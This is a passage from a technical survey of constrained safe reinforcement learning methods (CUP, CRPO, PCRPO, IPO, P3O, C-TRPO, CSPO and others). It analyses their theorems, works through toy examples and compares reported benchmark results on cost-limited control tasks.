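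FOCOPS was also fairly easy to tune. Removing the cap on λ lowered performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of κ performed 7.4% worse than the best value, 1.5.

### CUP

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, return to PCPO's order of a reward step followed by a projection onto the safe set, but use only first-order gradients. The two steps are

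1. maximise surrogate reward − α_k √KL(π_k, π), which gives an intermediate policy;
2. find the policy closest to the intermediate one, subject to surrogate cost + β_k √KL(π_k, π) ≤ d.

The term with β_k is a safety margin that grows with the size of the move. In the two-action example with β_k = 0.5, a policy at p = 0.3 can move only to about 0.36 in one update, although its predicted cost would be correct up to 0.4.

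CUP's theoretical contribution is a new set of surrogate bounds that, unlike CPO's, account for generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Most implementations estimate advantages with GAE, which blends short-range and long-range estimates using a weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is 0, CUP's bounds reduce to CPO's. For larger weights, the error term grows with the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 0.95, going from one state to 1,000 makes the error term about 940 times as large, so the bound is of no practical use for a robot with continuous states.

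The theorem on CUP's updates also gets the effect of β_k backwards. It states that the permitted violation is proportional to β_k, and Yang, Ji and colleagues infer that the method becomes safe as β_k goes to zero. By their own cost bound, the true cost is at most the surrogate plus some constant K times √KL. Combined with the second step, where β_k sets the safety margin, this gives a cost of at most d + (K − β_k)√KL, so a larger β_k is safer. At β_k = 0, there is no margin to offset the surrogate's error.

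Like FOCOPS, CUP keeps a multiplier, λ, in practice. It solves the projection by taking gradient steps to minimize the distance from the improved policy plus λ times the constraint, and it carries λ over from one round to the next. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, which uses λ to weigh cost against reward, CUP uses it to weigh cost against this distance. If λ is still too small, the projected policy exceeds the cost limit even by CUP's own estimate.

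The main experiment averaged ten seeds over the last 500 iterations. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Task | Limit | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1030.2, 120.8 | 90.8, 174.8 | 1662.5, 101.3 | 1743.7, 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 875.9, 76.6 | 214.9, 36.6 | 1687.7, 102.3 | 2025.6, 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8, 42.1 | 37.7, 74.4 | 28.2, 26.5 | 33.4, 23.3 |
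| Humanoid | 20 | 327.0, 26.1 | 962.1, 48.7 | 542.5, 20.0 | 1066.8, 19.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 237.5, 43.6 | 525.2, 50.8 | 713.0, 47.7 | 768.7, 48.2 |

CUP was the only algorithm within the cost limit on all five tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which the table omits, also exceeded the limit on some tasks. CUP had the highest return on every task except Swimmer, where PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian had higher returns but incurred two to three times the permitted cost.

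CUP's lead in return is less certain. On Humanoid, with almost the same cost limit, Zhang, Vuong and Ross reported returns of 4,529.7 for FOCOPS and 3,952.7 for CPO, both far above CUP's 1,066.8. FOCOPS also did better in its original experiments on Ant and Humanoid-Circle than CUP did in the table. Differences in training length or settings could explain the gaps, but the table's ranking would then depend on those choices.

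### Whether projection keeps training safe

The table is poor evidence that projection alone keeps policies within the cost limit. PCPO, the purest projection method of the three, ended at more than twice the permitted cost on Humanoid and three times on Swimmer. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP each finished above the limit on seven of eight navigation tasks.

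PCPO and CUP project onto an estimate of the safe set, which has the same errors as CPO's cost predictions. PCPO also treats the cost as linear in the parameters and, unlike CPO, has no line search to catch the resulting error. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the projected policy may therefore violate the constraint. When they cut the batch to 1% of its original size, reward and cost fluctuated more, although PCPO still did better than CPO.

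The linear approximation is most dangerous after a large violation, when the projection extrapolates furthest. Suppose the two-action policy is a sigmoid of one parameter, as in a typical network, and starts at p = 0.9. The curve is nearly flat there, so PCPO predicts that reaching 0.4 requires a very large parameter change. The policy lands at p = 0.03, loses over 90% of the available reward and needs about seven updates to recover it. In this example the error leaves the policy below the cost limit, but if the cost curved the other way, the same extrapolation would leave it above the limit.

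A more cautious estimate of the safe set can prevent such violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) projects onto the set of policies that would meet the cost limit even under the highest costs and the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm uses a fallback policy. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy run in training is safe, and so is the final policy, whose visiting frequencies are the average of theirs.

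Caution reduces reward early on. In the two-action example, a margin of two standard deviations would hold p at about 0.3 after 100 episodes, which puts the reward a quarter below the best. After 10,000 episodes, p would be about 0.39. The method also relies on estimates of the transition probabilities, which are much harder to obtain for a robot than for a small table of states.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) applies projection directly to a network's weights. In a toy regression problem, the target function broke the constraint over part of its range. Starting from a safe function, the network fitted the target where the constraint allowed and levelled off at the boundary elsewhere, with no violations. A soft penalty needed tuning and did not guarantee that the constraint would hold. The result is encouraging, but much of the error in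 reinforcement learning arises because a changed policy visits different future states, which does not happen in regression.

Another approach corrects individual actions instead of changing the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a safeguard that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one before the agent carries it out. An action counts as safe only if some policy can satisfy the constraints at every later step. Checking only the current state is not enough. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that a safe state can still lead to a violation when the system's actuators are limited.

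An action safeguard can prevent violations that a limit on average cost would permit, but the designer must be able to compute the safe actions in advance. It also solves a different problem, since in the two-action example it could allow or forbid "fast" but could not hold the agent to choosing it 40% of the time.

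## How CRPO switches between reward and cost

Each update in CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) either raises reward or lowers cost, depending on the latest cost estimate, whereas CPO and the projection methods balance the two within a single update. Xu and colleagues proved that CRPO finds a nearly optimal policy, but their theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from those the algorithm judged feasible, so the final policy can still exceed the cost limit.

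### One round of CRPO

Each round has three steps, where ζ is a small tolerance:

1. Estimate the reward and cost values of the current policy, and from them its J_C.
2. If the estimate is at most d + ζ, record the policy and take one step to raise reward.
3. Otherwise, take one step to lower cost and do not record the policy.

After the last round, the algorithm returns one of the recorded policies, chosen uniformly at random. If more than one cost is too high in a round, it lowers any one of them. According to *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, that step may raise another cost, and a separate method called GradS tries to resolve this conflict.

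CRPO can take its steps with any standard algorithm, such as TRPO or PPO. With TRPO, CRPO's cost step is the same as CPO's recovery step. CRPO leaves out CPO's intermediate case, where a single step increases reward while holding the predicted cost at the limit.

CRPO needs no multiplier because the choice between a reward step and a cost step depends only on the sign of the measured excess. An excess of 0.1 and an excess of 100 both lead to a cost step. CRPO also needs no feasible starting policy, since it takes cost steps until the policy is within the limit, although every policy run before then violates the limit. PPO-Lagrangian does not need a feasible start either, so CRPO's main practical advantage over it is that users do not have to choose a starting value or learning rate for λ.

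The idea of switching is much older than CRPO. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) traces it to work by Polyak in 1967. For CRPO, Xu and colleagues adapted Lan and Zhou's 2016 method for convex problems with one constraint.

### Why switching works

Like the analysis of NPG-PD, the proof tracks the KL divergence from the best feasible policy π* to the current policy π_t. With natural gradient steps of size α, and ignoring small errors for now:

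- a reward step lowers the divergence by at least α(J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t));
- a cost step lowers it by at least α(J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*)).

CRPO takes a cost step only when the measured cost is above d + ζ, and π* has a cost of at most d. Each cost step therefore lowers the divergence between π* and the policy by at least αζ, even though the step doesn't use the reward.

The divergence cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of cost steps. T cost steps would lower it by αζT. Xu and colleagues choose ζ so that αζT is at least twice the starting divergence plus all the errors, which is more than the divergence can fall. Some steps must therefore be reward steps, so the set of recorded policies is not empty.

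The same reasoning bounds the reward. If fewer than half the steps are reward steps, the cost steps alone account for the whole possible fall, and the recorded policies must on average earn at least as much as π*. If at least half are reward steps, their total reward gap is limited and spread over at least T/2 policies. Setting α and ζ proportional to 1/√T makes the average gap shrink at the same rate.

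The proof requires only that a feasible policy exist. It does not use the Slater condition, which requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, so unlike the theorem for NPG-PD, it applies when the limit is zero collisions.

### What the theorem covers

For tabular policies, the theorem bounds both the reward gap and the violation by a constant times

√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. NPG-PD has the same 1/√T rate, and its bound does not grow with the number of states, but it assumes exact values. CRPO's theorem includes the error from learning the values. Each round needs about T value-learning steps, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁴ value-learning steps.

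The constants are large even for tiny problems. In the two-action example, starting from p = 0.5, the theorem's tolerance is about 20/√T. At T = 1,000 it is 0.63, which is loose enough to allow even p = 1, so CRPO would never take a cost step. A tolerance of 0.05 would require about 158,000 rounds.

For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove the 1/√T rate up to an error proportional to 1/m^(1/8), where m is the width of a two-layer network with fixed output weights. Halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. The policy may also exceed the limit by the full prescribed tolerance, which contains a term that grows with m. The stated bound on the violation omits this growth. Xu and colleagues present their rate as a clear improvement on the 1/T^(1/4) rate that Ding and colleagues proved for NPG-PD's violation in 2020, but Ding and colleagues' 2022 analysis removed that advantage.

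Drawing at random from the recorded policies resembles using a mixture policy, but CRPO's cost guarantee is stronger than NPG-PD's. NPG-PD's stored policies meet the limit only on average, so low-cost policies can offset high-cost ones. CRPO records a policy only if that policy's own estimated cost is within d + ζ. It guarantees reward only on average, however, so a single draw may earn little. If the estimates are accurate, a user could instead keep the recorded policy with the highest reward, which would satisfy both bounds.

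The theorem does not cover the policies that CRPO ran but did not record, or the final policy produced by the last update, which CRPO never tests.

### Hovering around the limit

In the two-action example, a natural gradient step of size α multiplies the odds of "fast" by e^α when it raises reward and divides them by e^α when it lowers cost. With α = 0.2, ζ = 0.02 and exact cost estimates, CRPO moves p from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.40. Because 0.40 is below 0.42, CRPO records the policy and takes a reward step, which returns p to 0.45. It then alternates between these two values indefinitely, so whether the final policy violates the limit depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

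The table shows how this pattern changes with the step size and the scale of the reward.

| Setting | Policies visited after the start | Recorded policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| α = 0.02 | 0.421 and 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.42 |
| α = 1.39 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| α = 0.2, rewards ten times larger | 0.83, falling to 0.40 in ten steps | 0.40 | 0.63 |

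Small steps reduce the swings, but the cost then hovers around d + ζ, so every policy slightly exceeds the true limit d. A designer can correct this by training with a limit of d − ζ. With large steps, the recorded policies have costs well below the limit, and when α = 1.39 their reward is half the best.

The last row shows that CRPO can still depend on reward scale. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps acts as a multiplier. It is 1 to 1 in the original problem and 10 to 1 when rewards are ten times larger, which matches the best λ in each case. But the larger rewards also make each reward step ten times as long, so most policies run during training far exceed the cost limit. TRPO's trust region avoids this problem.

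### The Cartpole and Acrobot experiments

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two standard control tasks. Both methods used TRPO steps, and the comparison used ten seeds. In Cartpole, the agent earned 1 for each step it kept a pole upright, for up to 200 steps. It incurred one cost for each step in any of five forbidden zones of the track and a separate cost for each step with the pole tilted more than six degrees. In Acrobot, the agent had to swing a two-link arm up to a set height over 500 steps, and it incurred costs for applying torque while either link swung in a prohibited direction.

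CRPO brought its costs within their limits much faster than the primal-dual method did, then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method also ended within the limits, but during training it enforced them too strongly or too weakly, and it earned less reward. The results appear as learning curves, so CRPO's advantage is hard to quantify precisely.

Xu and colleagues started the baseline's multiplier at zero and tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. The best rate was ten times higher for Cartpole (0.005) than for Acrobot (0.0005), which supports their point that multipliers need tuning for each task. But they did not compare CRPO with a PID controller, which also responds quickly, or with CPO, so the experiments show only that CRPO beat an ordinary multiplier on two small tasks.

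The main CRPO runs used a tolerance of 0.5. On Acrobot, tolerances of 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave nearly identical curves. The similarity is reassuring but a little odd, since a policy that hovers around d + ζ should have a cost 9.5 higher at a tolerance of 10 than at 0.5. Perhaps that difference was small compared with the total cost of a 500-step episode. A tolerance of 10 would matter much more on a navigation task with a limit of 25.

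### Is an immediate switch better than a slow multiplier?

Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO benefits from switching immediately, whereas a multiplier can keep penalising cost long after the policy has become feasible. The two-action example supports this. With the same step size as the earlier NPG-PD run (α = 1.39), CRPO's policies exceed the limit by a total of 50 over 1,000 rounds, compared with about 240 for NPG-PD.

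But CRPO wastes much of its movement, because cost steps partly undo reward steps. In the two-parameter example from CPO, a reward step of the permitted length is (0.10, 0.10) and a cost step is (0, −0.14). Near the limit, CRPO takes about 59% reward steps and 41% cost steps, so reward rises by about 0.06 per round on average. CPO gains 0.14 per update there, and PCPO gains 0.10.

Noise in the cost estimates also causes wrong switches. With 100 episodes per round, the estimated cost of a policy at p = 0.45 falls within d + ζ about 30% of the time. CRPO then records the policy and raises its cost further. In the long run, about a quarter of the recorded policies have p at 0.45 or above, whereas with exact estimates they all have p = 0.40.

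One remedy is to base the switch on both the latest measurement and a corrected running estimate from earlier rounds, as *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) does. On a constrained version of Cartpole, this raised reward faster than switching based on the latest measurement alone. When many clients each estimate the constraint, *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* replaces the largest violation with a smooth approximation, so that one client's noisy estimate has less influence.

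If no policy can meet the limit, CRPO takes only cost steps, so it stops optimizing reward and has no recorded policy to return. This happens if "slow" costs 0.5 instead of 0. If the cost of "slow" then drops to 0 after 100 rounds, CRPO has no inflated multiplier λ to bring back down, but recovery is still delayed because p is almost zero and needs about 48 reward steps to get back to 0.40.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, make a similar criticism that applies even when the cost limit can be met. They say that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, CRPO and its successor PCRPO reduce cost almost exclusively and perform the task poorly. Their algorithm, for problems with a limit of zero, has no separate cost phase. Each update needs to achieve only a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction the trust region allows, and it uses the remaining freedom to improve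 reward.

In the two-parameter example with β = 0.7, Wagner and colleagues' practical step lowers cost by 0.10 and reward by 0.08, while a pure cost step lowers both by 0.14. They prove that, for finite problems with exact updates and β below 1, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. Their guarantee that the practical version increases reward holds only when the step is small enough and reducing cost does not itself reduce reward.

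### PCRPO and combined gradients

In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) criticise CRPO for alternating between reward and cost steps when the cost is near its limit. Their method, PCRPO, puts a band around the limit. It takes a cost step when the cost is above the band and a reward step when the cost is below it, as CRPO would. When the cost is inside the band, it combines the reward and cost gradients.

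Let g_R be the direction that raises reward and g_C the direction that lowers cost. If the angle between them is at most 90°, PCRPO uses their average. If it is larger, each direction partly works against the other, so PCRPO first removes the conflicting parts:

g_R⁺ = g_R − (g_R·g_C / |g_C|²) g_C

g_C⁺ = g_C − (g_C·g_R / |g_R|²) g_R

PCRPO then averages g_R⁺ and g_C⁺. In the two-parameter example, g_R = (1, 1) and g_C = (0, −1), which gives g_R⁺ = (1, 0) and g_C⁺ = (0.5, −0.5). Their average, (0.75, −0.25), both raises reward and lowers cost. With the same step length as before, PCRPO stays around the bottom of the band and gains about 0.12 reward per round, twice as much as CRPO.

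PCRPO fails when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because both projections are then zero. This happens in the two-action example, where only p can change. With a band from 0.3 to 0.5 and α = 0.2, a policy starting at p = 0.2 stops at 0.31, while one starting at 0.6 stops at 0.45, above the limit. Some versions of PCRPO shrink the band during training, which would eventually free a stuck policy but also bring back CRPO's switching.

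Gu and colleagues claim monotonic improvement and convergence to the optimum for every angle below 180°, but their theorems only bound the change in J_R − J_C after a combined step. Apart from a constant, this difference is the Lagrangian with λ fixed at 1, so it can increase while the policy still exceeds the cost limit. Steady improvement alone doesn't guarantee convergence to the optimum. Gu and colleagues also argue that when gradients conflict, projecting them gives a combined gradient at least as long as averaging them does. This fails for gradients of lengths 2 and 1 that point in opposite directions, because their average has length 0.5 but their projections are zero.

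In the PCRPO paper's experiments, PCRPO earned more reward and controlled cost better than CRPO on a walking task and a standing-up task. Both tasks were designed for the paper, and safety training began only after 640,000 steps. On two speed-limited tasks from OmniSafe, PCRPO met the limit while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did not. PCPO was safe on one of these tasks but earned less reward than PCRPO.

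These results suggest PCRPO is a useful refinement, but they don't show that it avoids tuning, because the band differed between tasks. The band extended 5 either side of a limit of 40 for walking, 300 either side of a limit of 1,200 for standing up, and 9 below a limit of 25 for the speed-limited Hopper. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) keeps PCRPO's division into reward steps, cost steps and combined steps.

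### Switching without strong duality

Switching may be most useful where multipliers lack a theoretical basis. Robust problems are one such case, because their duality gap can be positive. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the dual problem by minimising

max(J_0/M, J_C − d + ξ),

where J_0 is an objective cost to minimise instead of a reward, M is a large fixed constant and ξ is a safety margin. Both costs are worst-case values over the possible transition models. Each update takes a natural gradient step on whichever term is larger, so the method works on the constraint when the policy is unsafe and mostly on the objective otherwise.

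If ξ is known, about 1/(ξ²ε²) updates provably give a feasible policy within ε of the best. If it is unknown, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ updates, and its policy may exceed the limit by ε. The feasibility result assumes that the optimal policy itself satisfies the limit with a margin of ξ, which is stronger than the Slater condition. This assumption fails in the two-action example, where the best policy lies exactly on the limit. In any ordinary CMDP with no duality gap, the assumption would mean that the constraint does not reduce the best achievable reward.

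On four small problems with γ = 0.9, an earlier method that relies on binary search took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long. Ganguly and colleagues also report that on Cartpole their method was the only one to meet the limit in testing and earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO. They did not assume a known ξ in these experiments, so the results do not directly test the feasibility theorem.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends guarantees of this kind to long-run average costs. It proves that, under a slackness assumption, about 1/ε⁴ samples are enough to bring both the optimality gap and the violation within ε. Without the assumption, about 1/ε⁶ samples are enough. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples with the assumption and a million without it.

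## Barrier and penalty methods: IPO, P3O and C-TRPO

CRPO optimizes only reward until the measured cost exceeds the limit. A barrier restrains the policy before that point, and more strongly as the cost approaches the limit. IPO, C-TRPO and P3O all work without storing a Lagrange multiplier. IPO adds a barrier to the objective, and C-TRPO builds one into the trust region. P3O instead penalizes any cost above the limit, with a weight large enough that exceeding the limit never improves the penalized objective.

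### IPO's logarithmic barrier

In interior-point policy optimization, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, maximise

J_R(π) + log(d − J_C(π)) / t,

using PPO's clipped objective for the reward. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit. A larger t weakens the barrier everywhere except very close to the limit.

The barrier's gradient is −∇J_C / (t(d − J_C)), so the policy moves as if λ were 1/(t(d − J_C)). In the two-action example with t = 10, this weight is 0.25 at p = 0, 1 at p = 0.3 and 10 at p = 0.39. The policy settles where the weight equals the best multiplier, 1, which gives p = 0.4 − 1/t. This policy is always feasible, but its reward is 1/t below the best feasible reward.

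Liu and colleagues prove that with m constraints the reward gap is at most m/t. At the barrier's optimum, each constraint's implied weight times its slack is 1/t, so the Lagrangian at those weights equals the policy's reward plus m/t. If the policy maximises this Lagrangian, that total is a value of the dual function, which is never below the best feasible reward. Liu and colleagues infer that the policy does maximise it because the gradient is zero. This inference is valid for unrestricted policies, but a neural network may have reached only a local optimum.

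Raising t closes the gap but makes training less stable. With gradient steps of size 0.1 on p, t = 50 and exact costs, a policy starting at p = 0.2 moves to 0.29, 0.37 and then 0.401, where the logarithm is undefined. If the code still applies the gradient formula there, the barrier's gradient has the wrong sign and raises the cost.

Noise has the same effect. With 100 episodes per update, the measured cost of a policy at p = 0.3 reaches the limit in about 2% of updates. At p = 0.38, where t = 50 would keep the policy, it does so in nearly 40%. Agnihotri and colleagues object that IPO assumes every intermediate policy is feasible, which can't be guaranteed in practice.

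### IPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a learned multiplier on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a speed-limited HalfCheetah. The limits were 0.1, 5 and 50, respectively, with ten seeds each. IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. The learned multiplier matched IPO on Point-Gather after a grid search, but it varied more during training and did worst on Point-Circle. IPO also handled limits on average cost per step and, in other runs, two limits at once.

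With the Point-Gather limit loosened to 1 bomb, CPO's average rose to about 1 while IPO's fell to about 0.25. Each earned almost as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart. A barrier that never switches off is useful here because it keeps reducing the safety cost when doing so barely lowers reward. In the two-action example, where reducing the safety cost always lowers reward, the same pressure only wastes part of the budget.

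The random starting policy in that test collected about 0.8 bombs. A similar start would be infeasible under the main experiment's limit of 0.1, and the published algorithm has no rule for that case.

Liu and colleagues found that reward and cost both rise with t, so a binary search can find a good value. They usually start t at the largest discounted return. This rule changes t in the wrong direction when rewards are rescaled. If every reward were ten times larger, t would have to be ten times smaller to keep the same balance between reward and barrier, but the rule makes it ten times larger.

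### P3O and exact penalties

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d),

with PPO's clipping on both the reward and the cost. The penalty is defined on both sides of the limit, so P3O needs neither a feasible start nor a separate recovery step.

In the example, the objective rises with slope 1 up to p = 0.4 and has slope 1 − κ after that. Any κ above 1 puts the maximum at exactly p = 0.4, which no fixed multiplier could do. Any κ below 1, even 0.99, leaves "always fast" as the best policy, so the limit has no effect on the solution.

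A penalty is called exact if it recovers the exact solution at a finite coefficient. If the coefficient κ is above the best multiplier λ*, an infeasible policy's penalised reward is less than its reward minus λ* times its excess cost, which is the Lagrangian at λ*. When the duality gap is zero, that Lagrangian never exceeds the best feasible reward. Every infeasible policy then scores below the best feasible one, since feasible policies incur no penalty. Zhang and colleagues state the result for κ equal to or above the largest multiplier, but equality is not enough, because at κ = 1 in the example every p from 0.4 to 1 ties at a score of 0.4.

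The required κ is unknown in advance because λ* depends on the solution. Dividing the reward gap by the slack gives an upper bound, but this bound can be far too high, and a very large κ does harm. Like CPO, P3O predicts a new policy's cost from states visited by the old policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approximation adds an error of order κm√δ to the objective, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the KL divergence of the update.

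A large κ also makes the policy overshoot. With a gradient step size of 0.01 on p and κ = 20, once p is just above the limit of 0.4, it drops by 0.19 in one step. It then needs 19 steps to climb back, so it averages about 0.3. With κ = 2, p stays within about 0.01 of the limit.

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to choose κ. The first multiplies κ by a constant at every gradient step, up to a cap, and stops the update when the policy has moved too far. Unlike a learned multiplier, κ grows whether or not the policy violates the limit. The second rescales the advantages to roughly a standard normal distribution and keeps κ fixed. They report stable results over a wide range of κ. Rescaling removes the dependence on reward units, but the threshold that κ must exceed still varies between tasks.

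Their main results average five seeds. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Algorithm | Ant Circle, limit 50 | Point Gather, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9, 46.2 | 4.57, 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5, 57.7 | 3.11, 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8, 27.7 | 3.49, 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1, 34.5 | 3.14, 0.51 |

P3O earned the highest reward on both tasks. On Ant Circle, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed well below the cost limit, so P3O's lead there is partly due to staying closer to the limit. Better-tuned multipliers might narrow that lead. The Point Gather result is stronger evidence for P3O, because it earned 46% more reward than FOCOPS at the same cost.

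One navigation task had two cost limits, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. Training with only one penalty left the other cost uncontrolled, but training with both kept the agent within both limits, even though it initially violated the hazard limit.

### e-COP's quadratic penalty

P3O's penalty is zero until the policy crosses the limit, and Agnihotri and colleagues blame the sudden change at that point for volatile training. Their algorithm, e-COP, adds APPO's quadratic term so that the penalty starts before the limit. e-COP is for episodes of fixed length, so it trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last.

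It also stores a multiplier and updates it by the ordinary rule, with β as the learning rate, so e-COP is a primal-dual method despite its resemblance to P3O. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the damped problem has the same solutions as the constrained one when β and λ are large enough. But a large λ is not sufficient. In the example, with β = 5 and λ held at 2, the best response is p = 0.2, which earns half the best reward. The update then lowers λ to 1, which brings the policy back to p = 0.4. Like other primal-dual methods, e-COP therefore relies on λ reaching the right value.

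### C-TRPO's safe trust region

C-TRPO leaves the objective alone and changes how it measures the distance between policies. Milosevic and colleagues replace TRPO's cap on KL divergence with a cap on

KL + β D_φ, where D_φ = φ(s′) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(s′ − s).

Here s is the current policy's slack, d − J_C, and s′ is the new policy's predicted slack. The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep at zero, such as −log x or x log x. D_φ measures how far φ departs from a straight line between the two slacks. For small changes it is about φ″(s)(s′ − s)²/2, so a given change in cost counts as a longer step when little slack remains. The algorithm treats any policy predicted to exceed the limit as infinitely far away.

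Near the cost limit, the update shortens steps that raise cost but not steps along the limit. As β goes to zero, it approaches CPO's update.

Suppose p starts at 0.2 in the example, with exact costs, β = 1, φ(x) = x log x and a cap of 0.01. If each step is as long as the cap allows, p moves to 0.24, 0.28, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.39 and then 0.40, rounded to two decimals. This takes seven updates, compared with four for CPO. Unlike IPO, C-TRPO does not stop short, because its barrier affects the path p takes but not the value it converges to.

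The strongest guarantees apply to idealised versions of the algorithm. If it could compute the exact divergence, which depends on the new policy's true cost, it would never violate the constraints after starting from a safe policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, with exact values and in the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy stays safe and converges to the best feasible reward. This proof requires a parametrisation that can represent every policy and move it in every direction. A table of action probabilities meets both conditions, but an ordinary neural network generally does not.

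The practical update has a cost bound like CPO's, but its error term depends only on the part of the cap left after subtracting βD_φ. If βD_φ is half the cap, the permitted excess is about 29% smaller than CPO's, which is still far too loose to be useful on long tasks.

The version tested also differs from the theory. The exact divergence becomes infinite at the limit, but the practical one reverses the order of its two policies. With x log x, which all the main experiments used, D_φ then rises only to s at the limit. A policy with little slack left can therefore move up to the predicted limit in one update.

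### What estimated costs take away

C-TRPO computes its barrier from the measured slack, so a constant error in the cost estimates shifts the final policy just as it does in CPO. Random errors can also push the policy over the limit, where the divergence is undefined. C-TRPO then takes CPO's recovery steps until the measured cost is below a chosen fraction of the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues set that fraction to 80%, or p = 0.32 in the example. The extra margin keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at the limit, where the trust region is tiny. It also lowers reward, because noise often makes a policy near p = 0.4 look unsafe, and the algorithm then has to move it back from the limit.

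The experiments compared C-TRPO with nine algorithms on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the leading algorithms, and its final policies met the cost limit on average, unlike those of CPO and CUP. Its total cost above the limit during training was clearly lower than that of the other high-return methods and similar to PCPO's. P3O's total was lower still, but its final cost was well below the limit and its return was lower. Ablations suggest that the new divergence and the recovery margin both reduce violations. Returns began to fall above β = 1, partly because estimates of D_φ are noisier than estimates of KL divergence.

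### CSPO adds a correction to a stored multiplier

CSPO, a 2026 algorithm by Belouadah and colleagues, resembles a penalty method but is primal-dual, because it stores a multiplier and updates it as PPO-Lagrangian does. Its addition is a penalty on the excess g = J_C − d,

(α/2) · max(0, g)² / |∇g|²,

where α is between 0 and 1 and ∇g is the cost gradient at the start of the round. Belouadah and colleagues derive it from the shortest parameter change that would bring the predicted cost back to the limit. The penalty's gradient asks for a fraction α of that change.

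Below the limit, the penalty is zero and CSPO behaves like PPO-Lagrangian. Above it, the policy moves as if the multiplier were λ + αg/|∇g|². To avoid overshooting, the correction is weaker where cost is more sensitive to the parameters. Suppose the two-action policy is a sigmoid of one parameter and has reached p = 0.5, where the gradient is 0.25. With α = 0.85, the correction adds 1.36 to λ. That is enough to turn the policy back even if λ is still zero, whereas PPO-Lagrangian would turn it back only after λ passed 1.

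However, the correction does not scale with reward. If rewards were ten times larger, the correction would still be 1.36, far below the required 10. The theory also guarantees a fall in cost only when the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α, and it does not guarantee safe policies during training.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

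| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.4, 27.5 | 19.3, 24.8 | 21.8, 22.0 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| Point Button | 7.9, 28.6 | 6.5, 28.9 | 9.1, 24.1 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| Car Goal | 27.4, 27.1 | 23.1, 28.3 | 27.7, 26.8 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| Car Button | 1.1, 34.7 | 0.7, 34.8 | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.7, 23.4 |
| Ant | 3124, 26.6 | 3043, 18.0 | 3134, 24.3 | 3232, 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6270, 30.4 | 5451, 15.9 | 6415, 25.5 | 6497, 18.0 |
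| HalfCheetah | 1826, 23.8 | 2749, 15.3 | 1841, 24.6 | 2008, 15.5 |
| Hopper | 186, 27.1 | 1597, 23.2 | 607, 22.6 | 1692, 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 45, 25.6 | 68, 16.5 | 64, 30.5 | 91, 4.8 |

IPO exceeded the limit on eight of nine tasks, although in theory all its solutions should be within the limit. This could be because noise repeatedly pushed the policy over the limit, but the paper does not investigate the cause. C-TRPO met the limit on all five locomotion tasks but only one of the four navigation tasks.

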